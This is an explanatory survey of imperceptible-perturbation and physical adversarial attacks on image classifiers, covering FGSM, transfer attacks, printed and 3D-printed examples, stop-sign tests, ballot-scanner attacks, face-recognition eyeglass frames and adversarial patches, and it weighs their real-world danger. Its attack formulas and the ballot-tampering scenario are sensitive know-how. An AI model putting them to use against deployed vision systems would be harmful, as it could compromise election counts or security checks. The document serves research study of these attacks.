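# Whether Imperceptible-Perturbation Attacks Mattered Outside the Laboratory

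## What an imperceptible perturbation is, and what it would take for one to matter

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known kind is a photograph changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but which is mislabeled by a neural network (a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, called parameters). The change is called a perturbation. Researchers have produced such images since 2013, and many of their papers give security as the reason for the work. An attacker might, for example, crash a car by using a pattern nobody can see to make its network misread a stop sign. The effect is beyond dispute in the laboratory, but that does not show that it ever endangered a system in ordinary use.

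Most of the networks in these experiments are image classifiers. A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour in each pixel, computes a score for every possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. (A detector also locates each object in the picture, which is harder.) Developers judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly in a set they kept out of training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best accuracy of 91% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 99.5% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of thumbnail-sized pictures.

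### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a classifier with high test accuracy often fails on a picture almost identical to one it gets right. They took a correctly labelled image x, picked a wrong label in advance, and searched for the smallest perturbation r such that the network gave x + r the wrong label. No practical method finds the exact minimum for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. In their most famous demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

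Random noise does far less damage than perturbations designed to fool a network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, designed perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the networks still labelled half of them correctly. The networks were therefore fragile only in particular directions, which random noise almost never hits but a computer can find. Szegedy and colleagues could not explain how a network that generalises well could be fooled this way. They guessed that adversarial images lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary ones.

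*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of attacks on learning systems back to 2004. The 2013 paper added imperceptible perturbations, which brought the field a great deal of attention.

### Measuring a perturbation

To study small changes one needs a measure of smallness. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use, all of them norms, meaning ways of boiling a list of changes down to one size:

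- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Every value in the picture may change, but none by more than the limit.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root. It can stay small when a great many values each move a little.
- The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels change at all, however much each one changes.

Researchers then fix a limit, written ε, and allow the attacker any perturbation whose norm stays within it. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most eight steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. The main public leaderboard for defences, RobustBench, uses that limit for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The limit stands in for "too small to notice", an assumption examined below.

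### Why many tiny changes add up

A year after the discovery, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and, along with it, a very cheap attack. They called the attack the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. J is the loss, the number that training reduces; it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J lists how quickly the loss changes as each value in the picture increases, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The method therefore moves every value in the picture by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training repeats many times.

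Why should that do so much damage? Take the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of the input values: score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 268,203. Suppose the weights are all about 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255, roughly 0.031. An attacker who raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one makes every term push the same way. The score moves by

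ε × (average weight size) × n = 0.0314 × 0.001 × 268,203 ≈ 8.4.

Now let the signs be random. Each value moves just as far as before, but about half the terms push up and half push down, and they nearly cancel. What survives typically grows with the square root of n:

ε × (average weight size) × √n = 0.0314 × 0.001 × 518 ≈ 0.016.

Both pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one shifts the score about 500 times as much as the other. If the classifier chooses between two classes by applying the usual logistic function to the score, a shift of 8.4 can take it from 98.5% confidence in the right answer to 98.5% confidence in the wrong one. A shift of 0.016 changes the initial confidence by about 0.02 percentage points.

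Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them over short distances, because designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train. Their results were consistent with this. With ε at 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, a single application of the method made the classifier GoogLeNet change its label for a photograph from panda to gibbon, an example that has illustrated the subject ever since. On MNIST, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, but ε was 0.25, a quarter of the whole brightness range. A person can read those digits easily but can also see that they have been altered. Even the early papers therefore included both imperceptible changes and visible ones that left the content intact.

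On the linear account, adversarial images fill broad regions rather than small pockets, so an attacker need only move in roughly the right direction and go far enough. It remains unclear whether linearity fully explains adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call their origin still mysterious and propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each label, they considered the set of all images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence, and estimated the set's dimension, the number of independent directions in which it extends. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the natural photographs in a category have a dimension of about ten by the same measure. A set that fills nearly the whole space of images passes close to every image,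 so a small change to any picture of a dog can make the network label it "cat". Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better. This correlation does not establish that lower dimension causes the resistance, and the linear and geometric explanations may well be compatible.

No one has eliminated the problem either. The classifier in that experiment had a test accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of zero. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation within ε. The standard defence is adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. The most resistant of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel reviewed reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. On ImageNet, defended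 models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same design. An operator who installs such a defence accepts lower accuracy on ordinary pictures even if no one attacks, which is one reason it matters whether attackers exist.

### What the attacker has to know

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The fast gradient sign method is a white-box attack, one that requires access to the model's internals, because the attacker needs the parameters to compute the gradient. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers or inside a car does not usually release those internals. Without them, an attacker is limited to a black-box attack and can, at most, submit images and observe the outputs.

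Black-box attacks are possible because of transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against a different model. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer on MNIST. They split the training digits into two halves, trained separate networks on each, and built minimal perturbations against one of the networks. These fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26% of the time and a network trained on the other half only 6% of the time, compared with an ordinary error rate of about 2%. When they scaled the perturbations up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the figures rose to 98% and 43%. It is therefore hard to make an attack that is both invisible and effective across models, since the smallest change that fools one model is often too small to fool another. On the linear account, transfer happens because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights,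 and so are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions.

An attacker can also train the stand-in model on the target's own answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), researchers sent inputs to a remote classifier, trained a substitute on its answers, and computed perturbations against the substitute. The perturbed inputs then fooled a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind 84% of the time. Against models on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, the rates were 96% and 89%, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the number of queries as 800. The researchers had created all of these target models through their own accounts, so they were not attacking the companies' own products. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports an attack on a commercial product, the image-labelling service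 Clarifai, with perturbations computed on openly available ImageNet networks. Most of the images meant to cause any error did so. Of the images meant to produce a particular wrong answer, 18% of those built against several networks at once produced something close to it, compared with 2% of those built against a single network. Making a speed-limit sign read as one specific other sign is therefore much harder than getting it misread somehow.

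### Three degrees of visibility

A limit on ε does not determine whether people can see a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner did not claim that any of the three norms matches human sight, and they were more careful than most. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those simply because other papers had. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is usually a large change by any of these norms, but nobody will notice it. People also notice some changes that are within the usual limits.

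In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), participants compared original images with altered versions and called 7% of pairs different at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people who had been told what to look for viewed bird photographs one at a time. They picked out more than 80% of those altered at 8/255 but did poorly on the faintest changes. Visibility also depends on the method of attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten viewers flagged 84% of one method's images and about 30% of another's, though both used an ε of 16/255. The most common benchmark setting, 8/255, is therefore borderline imperceptible at best to a viewer who is looking for changes. Invisible attacks do exist, however, and one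 limited to 1/255, a single step per colour value, cut the accuracy of the bird study's undefended classifier from 73.7% to 0.15%.

How visible an attack can be and still succeed depends on who is watching, so it helps to distinguish three cases when judging real danger. An imperceptible perturbation is one that a person comparing the altered image with the original would not notice. A visible but unsuspicious change can be seen but gives no cause for alarm, such as loudly patterned spectacle frames or a sticker that passes for graffiti. A conspicuous change is one that anybody would recognise as tampering, and it works only where nobody is looking or nobody minds. These cases simplify a finer grading of attackers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of pirates who stream a boxing match and crop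 the picture to get past copyright filters. Their viewers can see the cropping but welcome it because it lets them watch the match.

People group these cases together because they all count as adversarial examples and exploit errors in the same networks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), for instance, treats imperceptible and "inconspicuously visible" examples as a single group with the clearest potential for malicious use. But a sticker that defeats a sign detector shows that the detector is fragile, not that the attacker would have gained anything by making the change invisible.

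### Four tests

An imperceptible perturbation must meet at least four conditions to matter outside the laboratory, and an attack can meet one but fail another.

1. The attack survives a camera. In the early experiments researchers handed the altered file straight to the model. Somebody attacking a car can alter only the scene in front of it, and printing, lighting, distance and angle all disturb the exact pixel values on which a faint pattern depends. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, were the first to try this with very small perturbations, using printed photographs and a phone. (Where a product accepts image files directly, as an upload filter does, there is no camera to survive and this test drops out.)

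2. It changes what a complete product does. Fooling the network on single images is model-level success. System-level success means that the car fails to brake or the gate opens, and between the two there may be further video frames, other sensors, ordinary software and a human check. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) lists the habit of attacking stand-alone models among the main limitations of the research, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems at all.

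3. Someone with a motive uses it. Academics have attacked production systems without malice, and a demonstration of that sort leaves open, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out, who would want to do the same in earnest. Silence in the record is weaker evidence here than for most crimes, since a victim may never spot an invisible change. The crash or the fraud would still be there to investigate, however.

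4. It does harm that an easier method would not have done. An attacker wants the result and has no stake in the technique. Gilmer and colleagues take the existence of a simpler route, one that needs no labelling error, as a sign that the adversarial-example framework may be missing something important about the system's security. Anyone able to put a computed pattern on a stop sign is also able to put a bag over it.

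## Small perturbations on printed photographs and 3D-printed objects

When an altered picture is printed and photographed, the network receives different pixel values from the ones the attacker computed. The printer gets the colours slightly wrong, the lens blurs fine detail, the sensor adds noise, and software resizes the result. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that, on average, 99.34% of the pixels in three digital patterns differed from those in their printed versions. Even consecutive images from one stereo camera differed in about 90% of their pixels, by up to 45 brightness steps out of 255. A perturbation of four or eight steps has to work despite changes like these.

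### What a printer and a phone do to the pattern

Kurakin and colleagues measured how much of the effect survives printing and photographing, using a white-box attack on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld Nexus 5X phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. A program used square barcodes in the corners of each sheet to correct the perspective and cut out the individual pictures. The researchers did nothing to make the perturbations more likely to survive. They capped ε at 16 out of 255, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise if at all, although viewers in later studies spotted many changes of half that size.

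They computed the perturbations in three ways. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one brightness level each (20 of them at ε = 16), recomputes the gradient every time, and trims any change that exceeds ε. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog is classified as an aeroplane, for example, rather than as another breed of dog.

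To express how much damage photography did to an attack, they defined a destruction rate:

d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X′)] · C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X′)]

X is an original picture, X′ its altered version, and T the whole process of printing, photographing and cropping. C equals 1 if the network labels a picture correctly and 0 otherwise. The lower sum counts the attacks that worked on the digital file, and the upper sum counts how many of those failed in the photograph because the network labelled it correctly. A rate of 100% means that none of the attacks still worked in the photograph.

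For the average case, they drew 102 pictures at random for each method and each ε, including some that the network misclassified even without an attack. The table shows some of the results as the share of pictures labelled correctly. The figures for unaltered prints vary because each row uses a different random set.

| Attack | ε (out of 255) | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print | Destruction rate |
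|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Fast | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| Fast | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

Photography reversed the ranking of the attacks. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class method fooled the network almost every time on image files, but the network correctly classified 60% of the photographs, not far below the 71.1% for unaltered prints. The cruder fast method remained almost as effective on photographs as on files. Kurakin and colleagues explain that the iterative perturbations are subtler and depend on many pixels having exactly the right values in relation to one another. Printing disturbs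 those relations, but it has less effect on the fast method's coarser perturbations, which only need to change the image in roughly the right direction.

Their selected case supports this explanation. They kept only pictures that the network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered, with at least 80% confidence. An attacker could do the same by testing many pictures on a computer and printing the most promising. For the fast method at ε = 16, the destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but for the least-likely-class method it rose to 87.5%. The iterative perturbations that produced the most confident errors on the computer were also the most easily destroyed, so they would have been a poor choice for such an attacker.

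They also applied some of the camera's effects separately, in software, to 1,000 pictures. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative ones, which suggests that the loss of fine detail was the main obstacle to the attacks.

Printing can interfere with image analysis even without an attack. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) reports on eight programs that try to detect morphs, passport photographs that blend two people's faces. At the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common, their average error rose from 11.00% on digital images to 41.85% after printing and scanning (guessing would give 50%). An experiment on printed attacks therefore needs unaltered prints for comparison, which Kurakin and colleagues included. Their network misread about 64% of the photographs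 altered with the fast method at ε = 16 and 20% of the unaltered ones.

At ε = 2, a very faint change, the fast method lowered accuracy on randomly chosen pictures by only 11 percentage points, and with about a hundred pictures in each group, a gap of that size could be partly chance. The effect was clear on the selected pictures, where the network misread half of the altered photographs at ε = 2, compared with 11% of the clean ones. So a nearly invisible perturbation can still work when photographed, at least on a flat sheet that the camera faces squarely. A phone app running a different model also mislabelled a printed picture of a washing machine, but the researchers tried only a few prints and did not measure how often such transfer worked.

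### Distance and angle

A camera on a moving car records a stop sign at changing sizes and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a perturbation could keep working despite these changes. They attacked YOLO, a widely used detector, with patterns computed on 100 of their own photographs of stop signs. To favor the attacks, they set ε at 51 out of 255, which is a fifth of the brightness range and far too large to be imperceptible. They report that smaller perturbations did even worse.

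They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the sheets were small, these distances correspond to viewing a real sign from a few metres away. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, respectively. The attack's destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one, presumably because the fine pattern blurred when the sign covered fewer pixels.

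Next they attached poster-sized versions to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO processing two frames a second. YOLO detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered printed ones. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball for two frames, which the researchers attributed to low resolution and ordinary error. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames to ignore an occasional mistake, and concluded that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

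The paper's title claims more than the data support. From 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. The attack was also crude, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because it disturbed all of the detector's outputs at once, including many unrelated to the stop sign. Some of their results also contradict the title's claim. When they computed fast-method patterns against a separate traffic-sign classifier, the detection rate was 47% from half a metre (67% for unaltered signs) and 7% from 1.5 metres (30% for unaltered signs), so the attack became stronger with distance. They suggest that these patterns were coarser and so easier to make out from further away, which agrees with what Kurakin and colleagues found about photography.

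The experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that a pattern computed for one view of a sign works over a limited range of views, which a car passes through quickly. The experiment tested only patterns computed this way. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions, and said that if not, adversarial examples might become a curiosity of little practical importance.

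### One pattern for many views

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) showed that a 3D-printed object can fool a classifier from many viewpoints. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that stays close to the original x and maximizes P(yₜ | x′), the probability of a chosen wrong label yₜ. The paper's method, expectation over transformation, optimizes over a range of views instead of a single image.

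1. The attacker lists what might happen between the object and the network, such as rotation, a change of lighting or a printing error. Each combination is a transformation t, which turns the attacker's pattern x′ into the picture t(x′) that the network receives. T is the probability distribution from which the attacker draws these combinations.

2. The attacker scores a pattern by its average success over T, written E[log P(yₜ | t(x′))], where E stands for the average. The logarithm matters here. Suppose there are only two views. A pattern that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.001 in the other has an average score of about −3.5. A pattern that achieves 0.5 in both scores −0.7, which is much better. The method therefore favours patterns that work tolerably everywhere over patterns that work perfectly from one spot.

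3. The attacker measures the visible change in the same way, as the average difference between the views of the altered object and the same views of the original.

4. Putting the two together, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

E[ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB codes colours so that equal numerical distances look about equally large to people. The number λ sets the penalty for visibility, so a larger λ makes the pattern fainter but less effective as an attack.

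5. Nobody can work out the average over every possible view, so the computer draws a random batch of them, finds the gradient for that batch, adjusts the pattern a little and draws again.

For a solid object, x is the texture, meaning the colours on its surface, and t includes rendering the object from some direction. Once the direction is fixed, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a background value, so the gradient can pass easily from the image back to the texture.

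In simulation, Inception v3 gave 1,000 flat pictures the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average under random rotation, rescaling, shifting, lighting and noise. For 200 combinations of a 3D model and a target label, the average was 83.4%. The researchers then had a turtle and a baseball printed on a commercial colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave some other wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in ten. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target label. For the turtle, "revolver" was the most common label after "rifle".

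These results showed that a change of angle is not enough to defeat an attack. The evidence on distance was less complete. The camera distances in the distribution for the printed objects ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the renderer's units, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance and a car on the road would cover a far greater range. The target was also a classifier, and a single object filled much of the picture. Later research has only partly filled this gap. According to *AdvScene* (2026), most studies of physical attacks still test a handful of distances and viewpoints, and do not track how the effect varies as a camera moves through a scene.

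The wider range of views also made the perturbations more visible. Athalye and colleagues required only that a person could still tell what each object was. They describe many of their examples as truly imperceptible and others as noticeably altered, and report no test with viewers. In simulation, the average colour difference per pixel was about a hundred times as large for solid objects as for flat pictures. They note that an attack needs a larger perturbation to withstand more conditions, and that the 3D printer reproduced colours poorly, so the pattern had to tolerate those errors too. The turtle is best classed as a visible but unsuspicious change. It plainly looks like a turtle, and people have no standard toy turtle in mind to compare its markings with, as they do for a stop sign.

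### Running the attack through the real printer and camera

Much of the later work on physical attacks dropped the limit on perturbation size and used conspicuous stickers and patches. Xu, Szyller and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chip maker Intel, tried to keep the limit while accounting for the distortions printing introduces in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). They reasoned that simulated distortions, like those of Athalye and colleagues, only approximate what a particular printer and camera will do, and that an attacker who must allow for every possible distortion needs a stronger pattern than one who knows which distortions to expect.

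The obvious remedy is to include the actual equipment in the computation, but this runs into a mathematical problem. To improve a perturbation the computer needs to know how a small change to each pixel in the file would alter the network's loss, and no formula describes how a laser printer and a phone turn a file into a photograph. Xu and colleagues got round this with a device called a straight-through estimator. If d stands for everything the equipment does, and δ for the perturbation, the network receives d(x + δ). They rewrote this as

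d(x + δ) = (x + δ) + [d(x + δ) − (x + δ)]

and treated the part in square brackets, the difference between photograph and file, as a constant when computing the gradient. In practice, they printed the picture, photographed it, cropped the photograph and gave it to the network. They computed the gradient for the photograph, applied it to the file as though the two were the same image, and printed the new version. The approximation is rough, but a pixel made brighter in the file also comes out brighter on paper, so the direction of each change is usually right. The attacks they used need only the direction.

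The researchers made 113 printouts, each with the same six ImageNet pictures, on an office laser printer and photographed them with a hand-held iPhone 13 Pro. The classifier, ResNet-50, classified five of the six unaltered pictures correctly. An ordinary 12-step iterative attack at ε = 4/255 made it misclassify all six files, but it classified three of them correctly after they were printed and photographed. When the researchers instead ran the attack through the printer and camera, ResNet-50 classified none of the six correctly at 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, and two at 2/255. Few participants in the viewing study mentioned earlier noticed changes at 4/255, so this is the best direct evidence that a perturbation can be imperceptible, or close to it, and still reliably survive printing and photography.

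The experiment was very small, however. The network misclassified one of the six pictures before any alteration, so only the other five could test the attack at 4/255, which succeeded on all of them. If these are treated as independent trials, the result is compatible at the usual 95% level with a true success rate as low as 55%. The attackers had access to the network's parameters and to the camera, which they used in a dozen rounds of printing and photographing. The perturbations appear to have been closely fitted to that equipment, because the network still classified three of the six altered pictures correctly when it received the files directly. The researchers did not test other distances, angles or cameras. They suggest combining their technique with expectation over transformation, which would answer Lu and colleagues' objection but, judging by the turtle, would probably also make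 the patterns more visible.

Their second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. In each of 20 still scenes, the researchers placed a painting on a rectangular screen and perturbed only the painting, leaving the cars and pedestrians unchanged. They attacked an object detector and measured its average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more of the objects in a scene and reports fewer that do not exist. A detection counted if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. With the unaltered painting, average precision was 43.29%. It fell to 33.20% at ε = 2/255, 17.12% at 4/255 and 4.22% at 8/255. At 8/255, missed objects rose from 306 to 436, and false detections rose from 15 to 110.

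A faint change to a picture in the background could hide cars elsewhere in the scene, but the test took place in a simulator, which is about the most favourable setting for an attacker. The attack ran for up to 200 rounds at these limits and could use the simulator's rendering of the scene in each one, with no printer to distort the colours and no wind or traffic to disturb the view. The detector was also mediocre before the attack. The result shows that small perturbations confined to one area can be powerful against a detector when the attacker controls the conditions, but not whether anyone could do the same beside a road.

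### Printed ballots

The closest follow-ups, from 2025 and 2026, are much larger and concern paper ballots. In many American elections, voters fill in a small oval, or bubble, beside a candidate's name, and a scanner classifies each bubble as blank or filled. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has taken over a ballot-printing company. The attacker adds a faint pattern to a favoured candidate's blank bubble, so that it looks empty to voters but the scanner counts it as a vote.

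A scanner removes most of the difficulties that a moving car creates. The page is flat, the distance and lighting never change, and software finds every bubble at a known position. Even so, printing and scanning weakened the attack on most of the models that Mahmood and colleagues tested. They attacked six kinds of classifier with full access to their parameters, at an ε of 16/255, which they judged imperceptible on paper. On files, the attack defeated all six completely. After printing and scanning, the simplest model, a linear classifier, still misread all 500 blank bubbles, and CaiT, a large modern network, misread 86%. Two others misread 16% and 4%, and the remaining two made no mistakes. A model's weakness on files did not predict its weakness on paper. The researchers attribute the change particularly to dithering, in which a laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots.

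Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, repeated the exercise with 144,000 printed examples, four models and six attacks. They also assessed visibility more carefully, by having six election-security experts look at the printed bubbles and decide by majority which perturbation levels were imperceptible. Half of the test bubbles were blank and half filled, so a model that read every bubble as a vote would score 50%. At the imperceptible levels, CaiT's accuracy on paper fell to 50.1%, while ResNet-20's never fell below 97.1%. For three of the four models, the most effective attack on paper was one that limits the sum of all the changes (the ℓ1 norm) and so allows large changes to a few pixels, although other attacks had done as well or better on digital files.

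Both studies assumed a white-box attacker. That assumption is more plausible for voting machines than for most products, because American voting guidelines forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary, although how that applies to a network's parameters is unsettled. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*. Some of their attackers could only query the model, with a limit of 10,000 or more queries per attack. Printing mostly destroyed these attackers' perturbations. Four of the eight models read every printed bubble from these attacks correctly, and in the most extreme case a model's accuracy rose from 0.4% on the digital files to 100% on paper.

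Other attackers in the study trained a stand-in model and relied on the attack transferring to the target. For the physical tests, the researchers trained the stand-in on bubbles they had already printed and scanned. With an ℓ1 limit that the panel of experts had judged imperceptible, the models' accuracy on paper ranged from 52% to 93%, and six of the eight were less accurate on paper than on files. As in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the attack worked better when the attacker used the real printer to prepare it, in this case without access to the target's parameters.

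Even a low success rate could change the outcome of an election. Suppose one candidate leads another by 45% to 43%, and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If the attacker marks every ballot and the pattern works on one in ten, the trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. Some of the leader's voters will also appear to have voted for both candidates, and the machine will return their ballots. If 30% of them submit the ballot anyway, as Mahmood and colleagues assume in a similar example, the leader loses about 1.35 points and the trailing candidate wins by about 44.2% to 43.65%.

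So far the danger is hypothetical. The researchers trained all of these classifiers themselves, and according to Acharya and colleagues, American election systems have not yet fully integrated machine learning of this kind. A hand count of the paper ballots would also correct the error, because a person would see an empty bubble where the machine had recorded a vote. Fainter patterns would make a correct hand count more certain.

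## Visible patches, stickers and eyeglass frames in controlled tests

A pattern that doesn't need to go unnoticed can be as strong as a printer can make it. Many researchers therefore stopped limiting the strength of the change and limited its area instead. The attacker may use any colours, but only inside a region that a person could cover in practice, such as spectacle frames or part of a road sign.

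### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first attacked face-recognition networks with altered image files. When they could change the whole face, an average change of 1.7 brightness steps per pixel defeated the network in every attempt. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, more than thirteen times as large. They judged the invisible attack far from practical and instead coloured the front of thick-rimmed eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture.

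An attacker in these tests has one of two aims. Dodging means that the network takes the wearer for anybody else, and impersonation means that it takes the wearer for one particular person. For impersonation, the computer looks for the pattern r that minimises

Σ softmaxloss(f(x + r), cₜ) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over several dozen photographs x of the wearer's own face. Here f is the network and cₜ is the person to be impersonated. The first term is small when the network assigns that person a high probability in all the photographs. The other two terms help keep the pattern effective after it is printed and photographed.

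- TV, total variation, adds up the differences in colour between neighbouring pixels. A low value means smooth patches of colour, which a camera records more faithfully than fine speckle and which also look more natural.
- NPS, the non-printability score, compares each colour in the pattern with 30 colours that the printer can reproduce, and multiplies the distances together. If the colour matches any of the 30, one distance is zero and so is the product. Colours that the printer cannot produce score high.

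The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each term. At every step, the computer shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip. The calculation could take more than four hours on a laptop. The printed front of the frames cost about 22 cents.

Three of the researchers wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. The attack was white-box, against two networks the team had adapted from a published face recogniser. One was trained to recognise ten people and the other 143, and both were about 97% accurate. Dodging worked in at least 97% of photographs in five of the six pairings of wearer and network. In the sixth, the wearer was the only person with glasses in the network's training photographs, and the standard frames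 never worked. A larger pair, covering 10% of the picture, worked 80% of the time.

Impersonation was less reliable. Of six attempts to impersonate randomly assigned targets, two succeeded in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. Operators normally accept a match only above some level of confidence, and when the team applied sensible thresholds, the six rates became 100%, 100%, 75%, 48%, 0% and 0%. The best-known attempt, in which the network misidentified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich, had the 48% rate.

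The team also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, as a black box, but only by drawing frames onto image files. They had trained the service on the same ten people. All four impersonation attempts succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition immediately in several images, so some of the effect needed no adversarial computation.

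Sharif and colleagues describe the frames as inconspicuous but left testing this with observers to later work. Their follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), reports frames that are more robust and less conspicuous.

### A patch for any scene

The frames suited one wearer and one network. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would work in front of any background, so that one person could compute it and others could download and print it. They looked for the patch p that maximises

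E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A pastes the patch into a photograph x at location l after applying t, a rotation or change of size. This is expectation over transformation, except that the photograph also varies. Because the average covers many unrelated scenes, the patch cannot depend on any one of them.

"Adversarial Patch" attributes the patch's success to the task that classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several objects, but an ImageNet classifier has to return one label, so it learns to pick out the most prominent object. According to the paper, the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. The paper predicts that an object detector would report a toaster where the patch lay and that the patch would not affect the rest of the scene.

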